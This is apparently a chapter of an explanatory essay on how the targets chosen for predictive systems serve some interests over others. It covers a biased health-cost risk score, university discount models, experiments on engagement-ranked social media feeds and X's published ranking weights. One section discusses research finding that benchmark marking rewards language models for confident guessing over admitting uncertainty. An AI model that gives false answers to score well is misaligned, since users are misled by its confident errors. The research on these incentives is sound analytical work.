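The team never explicitly debated these ethical questions. The cost and availability of data influenced the target much more. Neither version used the interest rate or anything else to measure whether a loan would be good for the borrower. Dealers were CarCorp's customers, so from the first meeting "quality" meant quality for dealers. This is a good example of an unexamined incentive, although nobody seems to have been hiding anything.

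The choice of target is easier to see in a case that Passi and Barocas mention, in which American universities predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, a university can offer $5,000 to each of four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four students each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. The university could instead use its data to find the most diverse group of students that would graduate at a given rate.

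### Equal costs and unequal illness

A case from American health care had more serious consequences. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

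The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients who scored in the top 3% were automatically identified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored in the rest of the top 45%.

The software's stated aim was to find people with complex health needs. Its target was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. Insurance claims record costs in detail, and sicker people tend to have higher ones. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the middle risk score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

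However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the threshold for automatic selection they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

This happened because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

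Two patients can cost the same to treat even when one is sicker. Suppose, for illustration, that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in a White patient but $1,600 in a Black patient, who gets fewer appointments. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $8,000 and get the same score. If $8,000 is the threshold for extra care, a Black patient with four conditions will cost $6,400 and miss out, although an equally ill White patient qualifies. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because less money really is spent on the Black patient.

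Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of this gap in two ways. First, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which a working system would have to predict.

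They also trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Avoidable costs here are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The 3% of patients with the highest scores under each target accounted for these shares:

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
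| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. Each model did best on the quantity it had learned to predict, so a team that checked its model only against the target it was trained on would have found nothing wrong. Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

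Payers care about cost, and the programme existed partly to save money. But profit alone does not explain the choice to predict cost, because non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies developed similar software. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The software failed patients, but it failed the hospital only if the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients rather than its most expensive ones.

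After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the researchers did not name the product and that eight leading health insurers declined to comment. ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms* identifies it as Impact Pro, made by Optum. New York's health and financial regulators warned Optum's owner, UnitedHealth Group, in a letter that the results could be discriminatory, according to *The Optum Healthcare Algorithm Bias Against Black Patients (2019)*. In 2020,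 Milliman, which also makes risk scores, tested its own models for the same kind of bias.

Optum has since introduced a tool called Value Connect, which it says uses quality measures, patterns of use and risk indicators to identify who needs support. But these inputs don't show what the tool predicts, and the software in the 2019 study already used diagnoses and medications. Researchers are also trying to correct related formulas. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two fairer ways to set payments to Medicare Advantage health plans, which account for more than $450 billion in spending a year.

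### A marking scheme that rewards guessing

A target can also favour some interests because of a convention that nobody adopted for commercial reasons. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how people mark tests. Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Developers use these tests to compare and improve their models, so the marking scheme becomes a target.

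Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Each can reliably answer 60 of the questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other model guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores higher, at 70, despite giving 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and to state this in the test's instructions. Here t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

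p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Because "I don't know" still earns 0, answering pays only if p is greater than t. The two models would then get these scores:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Guessing still scores better than abstaining at a threshold of 0.2, because a 25% chance of being right is above that threshold. At the higher thresholds, the model that abstains scores higher.

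Ordinary marking, where t is 0, treats a false answer as no worse than no answer, so it is not neutral, though it seems to be. That may be fine for a pub quiz, but few people would accept it from a doctor. No other value of t is neutral either. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error would do, but that this varies with the question, the use and the user. They would rather announce a somewhat arbitrary threshold than leave it unstated, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

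Many tests for language models resemble human exams, in which answers are mostly marked right or wrong. Some exams deduct points for errors, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests for language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still have rated an admission of ignorance below an answer containing errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of several of these tests.

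The rule now affects companies that compete on test scores, although it did not begin as a way to make money. A developer whose model answered "I don't know" would fall in the rankings unless its rivals' models did the same. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding a few tests for hallucination would achieve little while the main tests kept rewarding guesses.

Kalai and colleagues show what the marking scheme rewards, but not how much hallucination it causes. They also show that some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to imitate text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any test has influenced it.

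### Choices that more information cannot settle

Choosing a value for t can be what *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) calls a hard choice. The paper takes the idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par". Such options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, and they are not exactly equal either. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it better. But someone torn between a feed that informs voters and one that keeps old friends in touch will probably still be torn if the first becomes slightly more informative.

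Dobbe and colleagues distinguish the lack of a shared standard from ordinary uncertainty. A designer who doesn't know what people want can try to find out, as the robot in inverse reward design does. But if the people affected share no standard for judging the system, there is not yet anything to find out. They think researchers who work on learning human preferences often mistake this situation for uncertainty. They quote Zuckerberg, who wondered whether "a fundamental mathematical law" governs who and what people care about and bet that there is one.

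Chang wrote about one person's choices. Dobbe and colleagues apply her idea to groups, where the choice becomes political because the people involved have different interests and unequal power. They want designers to consult those affected when deciding what a system is for, what information it uses, what it optimises and how people will use it. They also want people to be able to object or stop using the system, and designers to be willing not to build it if disagreement persists.

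An engineer choosing a target on a deadline could object that this view offers little help. Calling every target political does not distinguish one that directs care to sick people from one that directs it to people whose care is expensive. A company could even use the view to defend maximising minutes watched as just one political choice among many. Researchers also reduced the gap in the hospital software without a public debate. They compared its scores with patients' illnesses and changed the target, which removed most of the gap in a test. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checks of this kind, in which a team tests whether its target predicts related outcomes.

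The objection is right about the hospital, but it doesn't refute the view, because some targets can be better than others without any being neutral. Even the check depended on choosing what to look for. Cost predicts illness quite well across all patients, and the problem appeared only when somebody compared Black and White patients.

Korinek and Balwit explain how people can rule out bad targets without agreeing on the best one. A society may agree that A is better than B and C but disagree about how B compares with C. They call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings that people generally agree on. Where people disagree, society may leave operators free to choose, or it may need laws and institutions to decide.

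In the hospital results, the avoidable cost target selected patients with more avoidable costs and more chronic conditions than the total cost target did, and a larger share of them were Black. The total cost target did better only at finding patients with high total costs. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, programmes like the hospital's mainly prevent medical emergencies and do not reduce costs overall. An insurer that wanted to save money and a patient who wanted care could therefore both reject total cost as the target.

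They might still disagree about what should replace it. An insurer might prefer the avoidable cost target, and someone with a painful disease that rarely leads to an emergency might prefer the illness target. More accurate predictions would not resolve that dispute.

Agreement is an imperfect standard too. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, and they suggest accepting near-universal agreement when not everyone can agree. That could let a large majority overrule the few people a target harms, though rights, which they also discuss, offer those people some protection.

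Dobbe and colleagues explain whom to consult more clearly than what to do when the answers conflict. They recommend qualities such as "solidarity" and "stewardship", but an insurer and a patient could not work out from these how to settle their dispute. They also acknowledge concerns that organisations use public participation for show. Even so, their advice could have helped CarCorp, where a conversation with one borrower might have brought up interest rates. Reward reports, which are meant to record whose interests a target includes, would also make such an omission easier to notice.

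Experiments can establish some of the facts that affect how much people could agree about social media feeds. If ranking by engagement made users less satisfied and more hostile to their political opponents, and brought no benefit except advertising revenue, most people could reject it without agreeing on what should replace it.

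## Experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

There is good evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people see, and some evidence that users would choose different posts from the ones it picks, especially on politics. It is much less clear that the ranking changes people's beliefs or makes them worse off. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Its users could choose between ranked and chronological feeds, so researchers could compare the two without the company's help.

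### Two feeds for the same person

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and, at the same moment, the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. Because each person supplied both sets, differences between users can't explain differences between the feeds.

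In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, ranking raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations and partisanship by 0.24. These figures are based on participants' judgements, but the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when the researchers asked it the same questions.

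Reading the ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. Milli and colleagues had predicted that these tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more sadness and anxiety, and anger increased the most.

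Engagement ranking can also affect what people see in a chronological feed. Someone may follow an account only because the ranked feed once recommended it, and writers who know that angry tweets spread may write more of them, which then appear in both feeds. Comparing the two feeds could therefore understate the effects of engagement ranking over several years.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds, chronological and ranked, in the summer of 2023. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists was higher in the ranked feed (27% against 22%). Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

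The effects of engagement ranking vary by platform. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Those users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Replacing engagement ranking with date order can therefore make a feed worse in some ways.

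### What people said they wanted to see

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Participants rated the ranked feed's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed.

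The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the 20 or so tweets they had for each person. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed and left readers happier.

However, the feed ranked by readers' stated preferences was more one-sided. Suppose a Democrat says yes to three tweets: a recipe, a football result and an insult to Republicans. She is indifferent to a Republican politely defending a tax cut, and says no to a Republican insulting Democrats. If the feed has room for three tweets, it will show the three she said yes to. She sees one insult instead of two, but no longer hears from any Republicans.

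In the study, the feed ranked by readers' survey answers was less hostile than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side. Defenders of revealed preference worry that people answer surveys to look virtuous, but participants trying to look virtuous would be unlikely to ask to keep the attacks on their opponents.

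Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Many tweets had the same score, and they had first ordered these at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, hostility fell sharply and the feed was no more one-sided than the engagement feed. In the invented example, a feed with room for only two tweets would drop the insult and keep the recipe and the football result.

The pool of tweets was narrow and about half came from the engagement ranking, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they may have tired of answering questions about some 20 tweets in a row.

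### The values people hold and the posts X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with the values people say they hold, because a person might say yes to a celebrity's tweet and still think celebrities matter very little. They studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024, using quotas to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party.

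The study used a standard list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. Participants answered a survey about their own values. The researchers then used a language model, trained on people's judgements, to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each participant followed. They estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

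To compare a person's values with those in the posts, they used the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values, d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings, and Σ means adding up over all the values. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. An invented example with five values shows how it works:

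| Value | Person's own ranking | Ranking by frequency in followed accounts | Ranking by how much the feed promotes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Nature | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tradition | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pleasure | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with the person's ranking | | 0.8 | −0.3 |

In the study, participants' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. X tended to promote posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and to demote posts expressing care for others. Participants believed the ranking matched their values better than it did.

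Both correlations are modest, and the negative one measures how the ranking changes the mix of posts, not what the final feed contains. If people follow accounts that share their values and the ranking shifts the selection away from those values, most of the posts they see may still match them.

Followed accounts probably match participants' values better because following is a deliberate choice about what to see in future, whereas a ranking learns from reactions in the moment. The posts that participants liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and party. But people reply to argue as well as to agree, and for replies the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats.

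Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. With replies at that maximum weight and every other action weighted the same as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total points. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people argue with a post they dislike, the system learns to show them more such posts, and they argue again.

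This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers observed 961 actions by 149 participants, of which only about 65 were replies. They wanted to explain why the values promoted were further from those of Democrats (−0.23) than from those of Republicans (−0.04). But posts about tradition and security might suit Republicans better whether or not anyone replied to them. In a repeat of the study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

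Stanford's summary of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim is broader than the data support, because likes and reposts were far more common than replies and mostly went to posts that matched people's values.

X's ranking may also have changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said that it no longer favours replies as it once did, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that X had recently raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, and that this cut "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger) by an order of magnitude.

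Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let participants set how much each value should count in ranking the posts in their feeds. In controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds reflected the participants' values and differed substantially from the engagement feeds. It is less clear whether people would go to this trouble outside an experiment. About a quarter of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already using X's chronological feed, which they had to select themselves. The rest used the ranked feed, but X showed it by default, so some of them may never have made a choice.

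The evidence that users would choose differently is therefore fairly good for political posts but weak for feeds as a whole, and it also depends on how researchers ask the question. Epstein himself told 404 Media that feeds built around people's values could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality".

### A week with fewer hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that tested whether altering people's feeds changes their attitudes. The experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. The feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, a browser extension reordered the posts in some participants' feeds as they loaded.

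A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or undemocratic attitude, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with opponents. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. About one post in ten did so at the start. The extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people, reducing the number they saw by 91%, and added extra ones for others, raising the number by 23%. Each group had a control group whose feeds were not altered.

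Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. The margins of error are wide, and the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

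The extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day and added only 11, yet the two changes had effects of about the same size. This could be due to chance, or a few extra posts in prominent places may matter more than many missing ones.

During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 4 points) in short surveys shown in their feeds. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. The changes to the feeds had no significant effect on time spent on X, likes or reposts, although the experiment could have missed small effects. About three-quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience, so few of them probably guessed what answers the researchers expected.

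All participants supported one of the two main parties, used X on a computer and had feeds in which at least 5% of posts were political. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, so the experiment did not measure how long the change in warmth lasted.

This is strong evidence that hostile posts affect attitudes, but less direct evidence against engagement ranking. Everyone in the experiment still had a feed ranked by X, and the researchers changed the position of one kind of post. Political posts in their data got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking posts by engagement might therefore show people more hostility mainly by showing them more politics.

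### Turning the ranking off and on

The large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 gave a different result. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) describes them as a collaboration between researchers at Meta and independent academics. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change over periods of up to three months. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from people with similar politics, did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

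A possible explanation from Gauthier and colleagues is that ranking had already influenced whom people in the 2020 experiments followed, since most had used a ranked feed for years. Those accounts would still fill their feeds after the ranking was removed. Some X users had not been using its ranked feed, so the researchers could test the idea there. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or unranked feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

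Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked one considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also had less favourable views of Ukraine's president and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Across all the questions about policy and current events, their answers moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views, as in 2020.

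The change in which accounts people followed was also one-sided. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and they used X more for news. The result remained after adjusting for these differences, but they may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as having a stronger wish to control what they see. The changes in opinion also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

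The explanation is also incomplete. Turning on the ranking changed opinions about Trump and Ukraine, but it had no effect on hostility between parties, which Piccardi and colleagues had managed to change. It had no detectable effect on people's well-being either.

### Five other rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far, which ran simultaneously on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up. Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that supporters of both parties were likely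 to value. The last added news from 95 credible sources.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. The effect on hostility was tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations. It was clearest for the ranking that moved insults down and the one that added news. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Only three of the ten outcomes they had planned to examine changed significantly, so chance is a more serious worry than it would be for a single outcome. The similar results from the week-long experiment make chance a less likely explanation.

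People's ratings of their experience on the platforms, another of the three outcomes, fell slightly. The fall was largest with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. This counts against the idea that users would prefer almost anything to an engagement ranking. People may dislike both political posts chosen for engagement and those that researchers think would be good for them.

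Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed. The extension also did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Experiments on individual users cannot measure the effect of adopting one of these rankings across a whole platform, which might be larger because writers would have a reason to change what they post.

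### Why the results differ

The main results on attitudes are these:

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of the change | Hostility between parties | Other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, on Facebook and Instagram | Up to three months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, on X | Seven weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
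| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked, on X | Seven weeks | No detectable change | More conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, on X | Seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Not a main outcome |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternatives, on three platforms | Six months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | No change in support for political violence |

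Hostility fell when researchers targeted particular content in people's feeds, but not when they replaced the whole ranking with date order. This may be because the effects of a chronological feed cancel out. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased the amount of politics, so a user might end up no calmer. The amount of politics in a feed also matters. Someone whose Facebook feed is mostly family photographs will notice little when a few political posts move, whereas Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained almost no politics.

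The choice of question probably matters more than the length of the experiments. Feelings about a party form over many years, unlike opinions about this month's news. Stray and colleagues found effects after several months, which they should not have if effects simply wore off after a week or two.

The 2020 work should be read with care because Meta was involved, and a company has an interest in finding that its feed is harmless. Gauthier and colleagues avoided working with X partly for this reason, and they note that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. But Meta's influence cannot fully explain the 2020 results, because Gauthier and colleagues' independent experiment also found that turning the ranking off changed nothing. Because they worked without X, however, they mostly had to take participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

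There is still little evidence that the ranking itself harms people's well-being. The ranking can make people angrier while they read, but neither of the longer experiments on X found a lasting effect on well-being. In the experiments that paid people to quit Facebook, quitting improved well-being slightly, but it also removed messages, groups and photographs along with the ranking. All the participants in the feed experiments were in the United States, and the teenagers whom the lawsuits against Meta are about may respond differently.

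### What a feed cannot tell about its owner

These experiments cannot show why a company ranks posts as it does, because a company that believes replies are a sign of interest would show people the same feed as one that only wants the replies.

Even a seemingly obvious sign of self-interest can mislead. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) reanalysed the tweets from February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the ranked feeds of 179. The difference could reflect favouritism towards the owner, but Musk's was also the account most followed by participants, and a ranking built to find popular tweets might have promoted his without anyone intervening on his behalf.

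Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking than left-leaning ones, but the difference disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's tweets were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its tweets. Their analysis describes who benefited but cannot establish the cause. If it is right, a rule that rewards agitation could favour one side without any engineer intending it. Such a rule could also have suited an owner who saw the results and left it alone.

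Nor do the feeds always fit the theory that companies squeeze out every minute they can. The alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day, as one would expect if Facebook had already tuned its feed for time. On X, they increased it by 0.32 minutes. Either X had missed a way to hold people's attention or it was aiming at something else. (People may also have spent less time on their phones, which the extension could not record.)

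Companies sometimes also have a selfish reason to listen to users. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that ranking content partly by users' survey answers can make people more likely to stay.

People inside a company can reveal more about what it knew. In his reply to the study of values, Bier wrote that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more" of the same content. He did not say how long X had known.

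## Ranking systems that leave fewer rules to engineers

Engineers used to write many of a feed's ranking rules by hand, and newer systems learn more from data. A company's interests and guesses can still enter the target through the choices left to people. X is a good test case because it published its ranking formula in 2023, when it was still Twitter, and has published a largely learned replacement in stages since January 2026. The learned system predicts what users will do, but people at X still decide which actions count and by how much.

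### Twitter's formula of 2023

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023. Its ranking score was a weighted sum of predicted actions, like the one in TikTok's leaked documents. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major platform had published such a formula before. The weights were not in the code itself, because Twitter changed them often and stored them separately. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and the software company PostEverywhere give most of these values:

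| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Click on the author's profile | 12 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as "show less often" or a block | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the figure in the table. Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

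A reply takes more effort than a like, so it may be better evidence that a tweet interested someone. But weighting replies 27 times as heavily as likes also assumes that the interest is worth encouraging. The formula doesn't account for tone, so a reply congratulating a friend counts as much as one arguing with a stranger.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's tweet about their news and a 1% chance of replying. For a stranger's provocative tweet, the chances are 2% and 4%. The friend's tweet scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185, and the stranger's scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.55.

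The negative weights can correct this if people use the buttons. A 0.5% chance of negative feedback would take 0.37 off the provocation's score and leave it at 0.18, just below the friend's tweet. Narayanan welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people steer the feed away from what they don't want.

### A learned model and a weighted sum

PPC Land (2026) reported in January that X had released the code of a new system, which Elon Musk had promised to update every four weeks. The system's core is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 model made by Musk's company xAI. X (2026) states in its notes on the 15 May version that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

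A feature is an input to a prediction. An engineer might once have added a feature for how often a user had liked an author's earlier posts. The transformer instead learns useful patterns from the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

X's claim therefore concerns how it predicts actions, and leaves open what it does with the predictions. The same notes give the final score as

score = Σ weight × P(action)

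The transformer can learn from past behaviour that a user will probably reply to a post, but not how many points a reply deserves, because records of replies don't contain that number.

The notes list 15 actions that people take in the app, including likes, replies, time spent on a post, blocks and reports. None comes from asking people what they thought of a post.

*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that political preferences once visible in the code are now in the model, which has learned from the reactions that populist and far-right accounts are good at provoking. Nobody can check this by reading the code. But even a model that predicts outrage perfectly will promote it only if the ranking system gives points for outraged replies.

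### Why a report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights were missing from the first releases, and some sites filled the gap with old ones. PiunikaWeb (2026), for example, gave the 12 points for a profile click as part of the new system. X published the weights in use on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. These are the main ones, as transcribed by Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*:

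| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Click on the author's profile | 0 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Since 234 is 468 times 0.5, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code made with the help of AI, explains the mistake. This formula does not count the likes or reports that a post has already received. It uses the chances that one particular viewer will like or report the post. A 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score, and a 0.01% chance of a report takes away 0.0234, so the two almost cancel before the viewer has done anything. (Reports that people actually make may still affect a post through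 moderation, or by changing what the model learns.)

According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. A rare action needs a large weight to make any difference. A small weight can also matter: a predicted ten seconds spent on a post adds 0.04 to the post's score, as much as an 8% chance of a like, unless X rescales the prediction first. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring how long people pause on a tweet, because people can't help staring at some things they would never share.

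Outsiders therefore can't infer X's priorities from the table alone, because they would also need to know how likely each action usually is. They also can't confirm that X's servers use these numbers. Musk said in July that outside reviewers would check whether the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until someone does, readers have to rely on the company's own account.

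### Changing the numbers by hand

X's response to "ragebait" shows how much its ranking still depends on a person changing a number. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Bier named the reply predictor as the largest cause. The transformer was working, and may have been predicting angry replies very well, but X was rewarding posts for them.

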